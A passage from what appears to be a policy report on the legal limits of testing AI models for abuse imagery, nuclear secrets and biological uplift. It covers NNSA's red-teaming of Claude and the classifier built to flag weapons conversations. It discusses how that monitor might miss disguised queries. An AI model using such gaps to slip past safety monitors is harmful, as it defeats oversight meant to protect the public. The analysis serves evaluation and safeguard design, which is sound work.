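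Lord Hanson had already opposed a duty in November, warning that it would put "unmanageable and unnecessary operational burdens" on the NCA and Ofcom. He also thought it would duplicate the Online Safety Act and so create legal uncertainty. In March he asked Baroness Kidron to withdraw her amendment in favour of a new government one that would bring more AI services under that Act. She replied that officials had told her the government's amendment would cover only chatbots.

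The minister had a point about the burden. By Thorn's rule of thumb about combining concepts, almost any capable image generator would have a risk to report, and the NCA would receive many notices about a weakness that was already well known. A speaker who supported the amendment's aim asked what standard anyone would use to judge a company's assessment of itself. The argument about duplication is weaker because it holds only if the Online Safety Act covers the models in question, and Lord Clement-Jones complained that Ofcom had been ambiguous about how the Act applies to stand-alone chatbots and language models.

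Baroness Kidron's Amendment 209 required an assessment, which a company could base on proxy tests without ever making an illegal image. But the NSPCC wanted a duty to use the testing defence, which would oblige every developer to obtain an authorisation. Ministers would then have to authorise small firms with poor security and companies whose conduct had already alarmed them, or else forbid those firms to do what the law required. A duty to assess fits better with a short list of authorised testers, since a developer without an authorisation could hire an authorised tester.

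The final Act's section on image generators contains the offence, its defences and the liability of company managers, but not Baroness Kidron's duty.

### Objections to making the images at all

Outright opposition to the testing power is hard to find. The peers who spoke with the most anguish about abuse imagery supported testing or wanted to make it compulsory. Their descriptions of the harm could still be used to object to testing, because a tester's image can be as realistic as an offender's.

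The most serious worry is the effect on real children. The Home Office factsheet reports that the IWF found a web page linking to AI models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. Running one of those models to confirm what it does would create a new image of a victim, and would wrong that child even if the image never left the laboratory. The government argues that without testing, the authorities can remove images only after offenders have made and shared them, so refusing to create a few leads to the creation of many more. This argument works well for general-purpose models, where a tester can ask for an invented child, but badly for a model built around a named victim, where investigators may learn enough from its training files or advertised purpose. Ministers could add a condition forbidding tests that reproduce an identifiable child.

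Baroness Kidron told the Lords that AI-generated abuse material creates an appetite in offenders, and the factsheet warns that it normalises abuse. Both harms depend on who sees the pictures. Showing them to a few trained staff in a closed facility is much less risky than sharing them on an online forum, provided the material stays in the facility and none of the staff is an offender.

A leak would remove that protection, and repeated exposure to the images may harm staff. In 2025 the government promised to convene experts in AI and child safety to design safeguards that would prevent leaks, protect sensitive data and support researchers' wellbeing. Powers to suspend an authorisation or fine a careless tester would reinforce those safeguards but could not retrieve a leaked image. That is a reason to authorise few organisations and to have software score the outputs wherever it can, so that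 fewer people need to look at them.

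## Nuclear weapons information: testing inside the classified system

Britain plans to let approved outsiders do something that the law forbids to everyone else. In the United States, by contrast, AI companies have so far taken their models to government employees who are already allowed to know nuclear secrets. Anthropic began doing this in 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile. The government's testers can legally ask the model about nuclear weapons, but they are limited in what they can tell the company afterwards.

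### Secret from the moment it exists

In the United States, nuclear weapons information is classified from the moment it is created, whereas most other government secrets become classified only when an official decides to classify them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or moved it to another category. Lawyers call such information "born secret". It makes no difference who produced it, as the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*, so an undergraduate who works out a weapon design alone has produced Restricted Data.

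The category dates from 1946. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the system, suggests that American scientists found such controls in peacetime less strange than they would have before the war because so many had worked on the secret Manhattan Project.

Officials do not keep everything within this definition secret. Under the Department of Energy's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the department presumes that new information is secret until the director of its Office of Classification decides whether it needs protection. The director considers whether experts already know the information, whether it would help terrorists or foreign weapons programmes, and whether its release would benefit the public. The director cannot classify information if there is significant doubt that it needs protection. Under the rules,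 basic physics and most information on civilian power reactors are generally unclassified, while detailed weapon designs are generally secret.

Most of a model's answers about nuclear topics therefore raise no legal problem. The hard cases are answers more detailed than a textbook but less detailed than a blueprint, and an AI company cannot look up which of these are restricted. The department's classification guides specify this, but the department shares even the unclassified guides only with people who have a need to know.

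The department's rules add a step for information that private people produce without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify it, in writing, and the department must then publish a notice, which need not give any details. This fits awkwardly with the idea that such information is born secret. A company whose model writes out a weapon design has Restricted Data at once under the Act's definition, but it might not know until one of those officials signs a document. That procedure could work for a single manuscript, but it may not work for a model that can write thousands of answers in a day.

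### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government used the Act against a private author. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He said all his information came from unclassified sources. The government sued to stop publication, and Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). As far as Warren knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

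The government admitted that some of the information was public but argued that the danger came from explaining certain concepts together for the first time. Warren concluded that the article contained ideas vital to the bomb that he could not find in the public realm, and added that selecting and assembling even the public facts had taken skill. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large and sophisticated industry, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing one. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly letting it publish could contribute to nuclear war.

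The injunction soon became pointless. According to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. After the press published another letter revealing the secret, the government gave up, and Morland's article came out that November. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in a one-word ruling, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

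No appeals court therefore decided whether the government may constitutionally forbid a private person from publishing a secret assembled from public sources. It is also unclear whether the Act covers publishing. The Act prohibits communicating, transmitting or disclosing Restricted Data, and Warren was convinced that this included printing it in a magazine. The lawyer James Goodale disagreed in the New York Law Journal, arguing that national security statutes usually distinguish "communicate" from "publish" and that the government had failed to equate the two in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. Warren's ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts, but there is little other precedent for predicting how a judge would treat an AI model.

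### When a model produces the secret

A language model could produce Restricted Data by repeating its training data. Under the Department of Energy's rules, an unauthorised release does not automatically declassify a secret, so a training document may still contain Restricted Data even if it has been on the internet for years. A model could also combine public facts, as Morland did, or work out something that nobody had published.

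Zhang and Henderson compare models with John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using public information. They report that the government classified his work. In their view, the chance of a model producing Restricted Data rises as models approach the ability of a physics undergraduate, and the leading models of 2026 are far past that level. They think a court would very probably treat a model's instructions for building a bomb as a communication of Restricted Data, even if the model had drawn only on public sources.

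They take the argument further for open-weight models. If anyone can retrieve a nuclear secret from a model's published parameters, the parameters may be "born secret", and nobody can recall them after release. If the developer instead runs the model on its own servers behind a filter, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. No court has ruled on either suggestion.

A tester faces less legal risk here than with abuse images, because the Act takes account of what the person intends or expects. It punishes people who communicate, receive or tamper with Restricted Data if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that the data will be used to do so. Communicating the data is also a crime if the person has reason to believe that it will give a foreign nation an advantage. An engineer who asks a model a question, reads the answer and stores it securely has a good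 argument that they meet none of these conditions.

The developer that releases the model faces more legal risk. Zhang and Henderson note that Warren seemed to infer the publisher's "reason to believe" from the harmfulness of the article. A court that followed him might infer the same about a company whose model gave away a weapon design, especially if the company had publicly warned that its models might soon help weapon makers. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that the industry was "substantially closer" to such risks than a year earlier. These warnings are useful to the public, and it would be unfortunate if they became evidence against the companies that give them. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a release in advance, as in 1979.

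### Who can mark the answers?

If an engineer without a security clearance asks a model about weapon design and gets a confident two-page answer, the model may have made it up. The people who could tell hold clearances and are not allowed to say. Department of Energy rules forbid anyone with access to Restricted Data from confirming the "classification status or technical accuracy" of suspected secrets in the open literature, because a comment may do more damage than the publication did.

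That rule concerns published material, but the reason for it also applies to a printout from a model. If an expert told the engineer that the second page was correct, the engineer would know that an unreliable guess was in fact a secret. If the expert said it was wrong, the engineer could rule out one possibility. Even silence would be informative if the expert commented only on harmless answers.

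Recognizing that an image generator has produced an abuse image doesn't require a security clearance. But a developer without one may not know that a model has failed a test for nuclear weapons information, and cannot be sure that it has passed.

The government could limit its report to a total score. If a model got 60 questions out of 100 right, the company would not know which 60. But a score of ten out of ten would confirm every answer, so the government would have to avoid small batches or round the figures. A total would also give engineers little help in fixing the model, because it does not show them what to block. A company could obtain clearances for a few employees, but they could not tell their uncleared colleagues which answers had raised concern.

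The company could avoid the problem by testing the model on unclassified nuclear physics instead, but this would show only that the model knows the public science, as any good model does. Anthropic acknowledges that the subject's sensitivity makes it hard for a private company to evaluate these risks alone.

### Taking Claude to the testers

NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic made the model available in a Top Secret environment with help from Amazon Web Services, and believed that no frontier model had run in one before. This solved the first half of the scoring problem, because government experts could write questions that drew on secret knowledge and judge the answers without either leaving the secure system.

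The experts looked for ways people could misuse the models, for example to develop weapons. The pilot ran until February 2025 and came to include a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but it told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

After a year of this testing, the two sides turned to defences. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, presumably as controlled but unclassified information. This dealt with much of the second half of the scoring problem, because the company can use the indicators to recognise and act on dangerous conversations without learning whether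 anything the model said was correct.

Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. They needed examples to test it on, but NNSA had to keep some of its information secret and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, some meant to be worrying and others harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

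Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. The agency checked whether the scores matched the right labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. NNSA was still telling an uncleared company which questions were worrying, but this revealed much less than confirming an answer would have.

### What 300 prompts can show

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025. The company reports that it caught 94.8 per cent of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. Every error was therefore a nuclear weapons query that it missed. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first reported the errors the wrong way round and later published a correction.

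Anthropic did not give the number of prompts of each kind, but the three percentages are enough to estimate it. If there were 300 prompts in all, the results were roughly these:

| Type of prompt | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | About 220 | About 209 | About 11 |
| Harmless | About 80 | 0 | About 80 |

These samples are small. At 95 per cent confidence, 11 misses out of 220 are consistent with a true miss rate of about 3 to 9 per cent. The classifier flagged none of the 80 harmless prompts, but a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 per cent of such prompts could have produced the same result by chance.

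A low false alarm rate still matters a great deal when real threats are rare. A classifier with a 1 per cent rate would flag 1,000 out of 100,000 innocent conversations about nuclear topics. If ten other users were trying to design a weapon, it might flag nine or all ten, but reviewers would have to find them among a thousand students, journalists and worried citizens. A test with 80 harmless prompts is too small to distinguish a 1 per cent rate from zero.

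Those calculations also assume that the test prompts resembled real conversations. The prompts came from a small set of examples supplied by the agency whose indicators the classifier was built on, and Axios reported that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train and to test the classifier. Anthropic does not say whether it reserved separate prompts for the final test. If it did not, the classifier was partly tested on prompts used to train it. A determined adversary would also try to disguise the purpose of the conversation, which may be harder to detect than anything in the test.

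Anthropic had some evidence from real use. The classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, recognised them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but the red teamers were using deliberately worrying prompts, which should be among the easiest to spot. At the time, the classifier monitored only a percentage of Claude's traffic, and nobody can count the dangerous conversations it missed.

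The 96 per cent figure measures the classifier's performance, not how much Claude knows. It would be the same whether the model had no secret knowledge or could recite a weapon design.

### What outsiders can learn

The public knows that NNSA tested Claude, including two named models from 2024, and that the agency then thought a classifier worth building. It does not know what the testers asked, how often the model gave accurate secret information, or whether Anthropic changed a model because of the results. The public evidence therefore shows that the government considered the risk of nuclear misuse of AI worth a year of its experts' time, but not how large the experts found that risk to be.

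Independent researchers cannot repeat the tests because they are not allowed to know the right answers. They could send Claude nuclear questions, but they might not learn which ones were flagged, since the classifier monitors conversations in the background. Anthropic said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Those companies would then have a filter, but they still would not know what nuclear information their own models could reveal.

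Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, but NNSA could publish the name of each model it tests, the number of hours its experts spent and whether they had full access, without revealing anything about weapons. It could probably also say whether it had recommended changes before release. Outsiders would still have to trust the agency's judgement, but they would know which models it had assessed.

Zhang and Henderson doubt that private arrangements will be enough. They think "backchannel conversations" with the government may work for a handful of large companies, but smaller developers will need published thresholds and a clear way to request an evaluation. They are especially concerned about open-weight models, whose parameters might contain the secrets, and about AI systems that might reconstruct the secrets through their own research.

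They also question whether restricting information is the right approach at all. They suggest that if ordinary people can use a model that reconstructs nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps towards a weapon. Phillips similarly thought his paper bomb showed the need for stronger safeguards on plutonium. Even with a perfect design, a terrorist would still need plutonium or enriched uranium to build a bomb.

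This is a strong objection to treating nuclear chatbots as an emergency, but the tests still have some value. Warren was worried about countries, which may have the industry and the material but lack some of the ideas, and good advice could save them time. But a government with a weapons programme would be unlikely to type its questions into an American company's chatbot if it could run an open-weight model in private, and Anthropic's classifier does nothing to prevent that. Testing open-weight models before release would do more, and the born-secret doctrine might give the government a legal reason to intervene there.

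### The dispute of 2026

The partnership depended on good relations between Anthropic and the government, which broke down in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Claude was by then available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 staff, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and uses of the company's technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026).

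An order to stop using a company's products could still allow the government to test them for danger. But NNSA's tests involved running Claude on secure government systems, which is hard to separate from using it. Neither side appears to have said publicly whether the testing continued.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation in court. In August, a judge in Northern California found the designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The following month, the company lost its fight to remove the label (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The dispute was not about whether Claude could help someone build a bomb, but it put the means of testing for that at risk.

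Other developers have also been moving into classified systems, though to sell their models rather than to have them tested for nuclear knowledge. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic deals worth up to $200 million each. Shortly after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Nuclear experts would still need their own agency's permission to question those models about weapons, and a system cleared for Restricted Data. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service for Secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. Such a service could let NNSA's experts ask a model secret questions and keep the answers to compare with the next version's.

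## Select agents: registered laboratories and biological tests that stay on paper

American law restricts nuclear weapons information from the moment somebody produces it, but its rules on dangerous germs mostly cover the germs themselves. An AI company can ask its model about growing Ebola virus and pay a virologist to grade the answer without a permit, although export rules may limit which foreigners can see the answer. The company may not possess the virus unless it has registered with the Federal Select Agent Program. Partly for that reason, companies test their models' biological knowledge mostly on paper, and there is much less evidence on whether the models' advice works in a laboratory.

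### Licensing the laboratory, the person and the pathogen

The US government's list of select agents covers severe threats to people, animals and crops, including Ebola virus, the bacterium that causes anthrax, the poison ricin and the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease. The controls followed the terrorist attacks of September 2001. That year, the USA PATRIOT Act made it a crime for certain people to possess listed agents, according to a later report by Congress. Congress passed further laws in 2002, and the programme began in 2003. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) reports that the United States previously had no national rules on laboratories that used these agents. The study, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers the programme as a possible model for regulating AI.

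The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the programme for agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture's inspection service, APHIS, runs it for those that threaten animals and plants. *Registration and related security risk assessments*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the duty to register, which has some exemptions.

To register, an institution must name the agents, the people who will have access to them, the rooms and the work. It must also write plans for security, infection prevention and emergencies. The FBI checks each person's records, and inspectors visit before the agency issues a certificate of registration. The certificate covers only the agents it names, and the institution must usually renew it every three years. Each transfer of an agent to another laboratory needs its own approval.

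According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report, 230 institutions were registered and 8,902 people were approved to handle listed agents at the end of 2024. Universities made up 36 per cent of the institutions and companies 17 per cent. During the year the programme carried out 196 inspections, approved 231 transfers and refused access to 18 people because of their FBI checks.

Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, anyone who transfers a listed agent to a person they have reason to think is unregistered can go to prison for up to five years. Unregistered possession is also a crime, even with a good motive. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample must report it, then register, pass the sample to a registered laboratory or destroy it. This rule is more generous than the federal defence for people who come across a few child abuse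 images, because it lets the laboratory finish its diagnosis.

The programme can also suspend or revoke a registration. It did so to 10 institutions between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 were registered, and to none in 2024. That year it referred one institution for possible fines and notified the FBI of 14 security matters. Nine of these were reports of lost material, eight of them due to faulty record-keeping. Registered and unregistered laboratories also reported 273 "releases", a term that includes spills and needle injuries, but nobody fell ill. A low number of sanctions could mean that laboratories obey the rules or that inspectors are lenient. The programme reports no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

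### What a company can test without registering

A biological test on paper needs no registration. It is also much easier to mark than a nuclear one, because a virologist can tell a company which answers were right without a security clearance.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI developer, shows how much a company can test without laboratory work. Reflection gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, a select agent. Some used a version of its Beam model and others used a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection scored the plans against 14 features that a workable protocol should have, and nobody tried any of the plans in a laboratory.

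Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but its evidence cannot support that conclusion. The company says the study was small and its results were not statistically significant. The participants also relied entirely on their assigned model, so the comparison does not show what they could have done without AI.

Reflection would have needed a laboratory registered for the 1918 virus to test whether one of those plans worked. Registration would also have conflicted with the purpose of the study. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that people who work with select agents need rigorous training specific to their research, and a person with that training is no longer a novice. Few scientists would want to change this rule for a better experiment, because an untrained person who made a pandemic virus might start a pandemic.

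A tester may need to register before growing anything. The programme treats the genetic material of some viruses as a select agent in itself, so a company that read a plan and then ordered DNA could already be subject to the rules.

But a pathogen designed by an AI model might not be on the list. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (August 2024) found no other general federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties. Other federal policies usually apply through research grants, which an AI company paying for its own experiment would not have. The company would still be subject to the separate biological weapons offence, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons*, that offence does not cover possession reasonably justified by "bona fide research" or another peaceful purpose.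 A company with a good reason might therefore be able to test a model's advice on a new and possibly more dangerous pathogen without the certificate it might need for a familiar one.

### Harmless stand-ins

Most evaluators who want laboratory evidence use a proxy test with a harmless organism that requires similar techniques. Another option is a weakened strain of a listed agent. The programme can exclude such strains from its rules, and it publishes its decisions so that other laboratories can use them. Exclusion is not automatic, and in 2024 the programme refused the only new request that APHIS received, for a strain of African swine fever virus.

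Evaluators learn more when a novice fails with a harmless stand-in than when the novice succeeds. Keeping cells alive and free of contamination is a basic skill in much of virology, so a novice who cannot do it with harmless material is unlikely to manage with a dangerous virus. A novice who succeeds would still have to obtain the dangerous material and avoid infection, and the model's advice may be better or worse for the listed agent than for the stand-in. As with abuse images, evaluators also learn little from a stand-in about whether the model's safeguards work.

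### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no instruction in biology.

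Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received only a goal for each task, and had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing an adeno-associated virus, a type that is often used in gene therapies and is not known to cause disease. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

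| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| The researchers' assumption before the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main comparison therefore showed no significant difference, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about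 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They calculated this estimate after seeing that the main comparison was weak, so it deserves less confidence than a planned result, but it does make a very large effect unlikely.

The models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

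### What the trial left out

Some of the gaps come from using lawful, harmless tasks. The trial did not test whether participants could obtain a dangerous virus or the materials to make one, or whether the models could provide as much information about listed agents as about the stand-in. The researchers also provided a fully equipped laboratory, simplified the DNA task and let people attempt the core tasks separately instead of as one project. These choices probably made success easier than it would be for a real attacker starting from nothing. They also removed much of the planning, where AI might have made more difference.

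The trial covered only novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with a basic university education in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. One of the trial's investigators, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), agrees that studies of experts are essential but expects them to be much harder to run, because expert volunteers are scarce, success is harder to define in original research, and the subject matter would need closer oversight.

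Comparison with a study done entirely on computers suggests that laboratory work was a large part of the difficulty. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), that study had 57 novices, and the models included o3 and Claude Opus 4. Participants in the laboratory trial also had those models. A company that relied only on the computer study would have expected AI to help far more in the laboratory than the trial found.

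### Newer models, old laboratory evidence

According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Participants got GPT-5 in August, with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Hong and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to later models and noted that specialised biology systems were already making fewer errors with DNA sequences, one of the weaknesses that had held the novices back.

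By late 2026 the models in the trial were well out of date. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September, still cited the trial as evidence on laboratory work. In November Reflection said that its own laboratory trials, for more capable models, were at an early stage. Other recent tests have used simulations. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) asked AI systems to design experiments in digital copies of real laboratories, and the strongest system averaged less than 50 out of 100. The most common error by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was accepting an explanation without an experiment that could rule out the alternatives. The benchmark measures whether an AI can do science by itself, so a low score does not show that the AI would advise a novice poorly.

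The internet-only group's results will go out of date more slowly, because they measure how hard the work is for a beginner without AI. METR argues that this baseline will make later trials easier to interpret, and proposes running them about every six months. Because developers test each new model in a hurry, trial results would often arrive after its release. This might be tolerable for a model on the developer's own servers, where safeguards can still be tightened, but not for one the public can download.

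Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial had a worse result, with AI making novices five times as successful. Their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the 2025 result and one another's forecasts.

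### What registration costs researchers

Scientists have complained about the cost of the programme from the beginning. In late 2002, Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported that the new rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 to implement in the following year. A 2010 presidential order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, created a more tightly guarded top tier of agents and acknowledged that the burden on registered laboratories could discourage research.

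In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite, over a fifth of select-agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40 per cent had spent research money on security upgrades. A former CDC official told them that a colleague was facing a year's wait for registration. By 2016, there were also 13 documented cases of laboratories destroying collections of microbes because they were unsure which organisms were on the list.

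The programme's figures show that some applicants wait much longer than a year. At the start of 2024 it had 12 unresolved applications, two of them from 2019. It approved one of those two during the year, and the other applicant gave up. The figures do not show whether the agencies or the applicants caused the delays. The programme is quicker with laboratories already on its register. The Federal Select Agent Program says it took an average of 19 working days to issue a final inspection report in 2025.

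The number of registered institutions has fallen from about 300 in 2016 to 230, and 105 withdrew between 2015 and 2024. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Some scientists may have stopped needing them because the paperwork was too much trouble, but we can't tell from these figures. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a literature review that found contradictory evidence on whether the programme had held back science. The burden on individual laboratories is well documented, but nobody has shown how much useful research the country has lost.

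For an AI company, the delay in registering a laboratory matters more than the cost. If a new model did alarmingly well on a paper test, the company could not register a laboratory in time to check the result before release. It would have to hire one already registered for the right agent, and even that laboratory might need approval to change its registered work.

### Does a fixed list work?

Critics of the programme say that it guards against yesterday's pathogens. Anderson-Samways and Acharya agree. They think the gravest biological risks come from pathogens that somebody might engineer, which a list of known dangers mostly misses. The biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby made a similar point in 2018.

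The list also changes slowly. The agencies must review it every two years (APHIS, 2024), but a review that began with a public notice in 2020 led to a formal proposal only in January 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The final rule came that December, and CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) left many of the proposed changes for a separate decision. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* announced the removal of five agents in January 2025. Three were species of *Brucella* bacteria, which had been the most commonly registered agents among the laboratories that CDC oversaw, so the programme had spent much of its effort for years on agents that the government eventually decided did not belong on the list.

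Defenders of the list can reply that it is clear, so a laboratory usually knows whether it needs to register and inspectors do not have to invent a standard for each visit. The list also covers some artificial pathogens, including certain hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and Covid-19. Some experiments on listed agents, such as making them resistant to drugs, need special approval. Between 2014 and 2021 the programme received 113 requests about experiments that might fall under this rule. It decided that 20 did, and refused eight of those.

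A more serious defence of the list is that the alternative, regulating organisms by the dangers predicted from their genetic sequences, may not work. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that such predictions would not be reliable enough for regulation for decades, if not more than a century. Recent advances in AI for biology may mean that this timetable is too pessimistic. Canada keeps a list with especially strict rules, but also requires a licence for other potentially dangerous research on pathogens, including engineered ones. Applicants must assess the risks themselves and plan how to control them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer this system, although they doubt that anybody can assess very uncertain risks well.

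### A model for regulating AI

Anderson-Samways and Acharya think the programme shows that licensing can work for AI. The programme applies during research, before there is a product to sell, and leaves low-risk work alone. Their main evidence is the 10 suspended or revoked registrations and interviews with three former CDC officials, who all thought registration was effective. The suspensions show that inspectors found serious violations, but not how many accidents or attacks the inspections prevented. People who have worked as inspectors are also likely to favour inspections, though the three did criticise the programme. One complained that some inspectors came straight from university and received only five days' training.

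The study also offers evidence against letting organisations check themselves. Unannounced inspections found more high-risk violations than scheduled ones. Dugway, a US Army facility, shipped anthrax samples after ignoring its own tests, which showed that the samples were still above the permitted concentration. An AI company that tests its own model could also ignore an unwelcome result, and an outside evaluator would make that harder.

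The comparison between select agents and AI models is weakest on theft. An inspector can count vials, and in 2024 the programme's records were detailed enough to reveal clerical errors. Someone who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

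## Export controls: when the tester's nationality matters

An AI company in San Francisco may need an export licence to let a South African virologist on a work visa mark its model's answers about dangerous germs, even if she never leaves the office. American export law covers knowledge as well as goods, and many of the people best able to judge a model's biological knowledge are foreign. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a paper in *Science*, by researchers working in the United States, Switzerland and Britain, that exposed a way to use AI to evade the screening of DNA orders and helped to fix the weakness.

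### Two sets of rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips and specialised radios. They also control "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use an item on the control list. In biology that includes unpublished details of how to produce Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza virus or ricin. A company can hold such information even if it keeps no pathogens or toxins on site and so would never be visited by select-agent inspectors.

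The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons, including germs specifically designed or modified for military use. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers them. The regulations control "technical data", the information needed to design, make or operate a weapon, and "defence services", such as training a foreigner to do any of these things. Almost any transfer to a foreigner needs government authorisation under the ITAR, whereas the need for a licence under the EAR depends heavily on the country.

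A model's answer about growing a pathogen would normally come under the EAR, and an answer about turning it into a weapon might come under the ITAR. One conversation can cover both subjects, and the company must work out which rules apply before it shares the transcript. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* estimates that an expert typically needs hours to classify a piece of technical information.

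Both sets of rules cover deemed exports inside the United States. The EAR treats a disclosure to a foreigner as an export to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Berkeley Lab, a government research laboratory in California, warns its staff that even a demonstration or an oral briefing can count as an export. Immigration status also matters, because the rules do not count permanent residents of the United States as foreign. A Canadian with a green card can therefore read everything that an American can, unlike a colleague on a work visa.

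### Why publication matters

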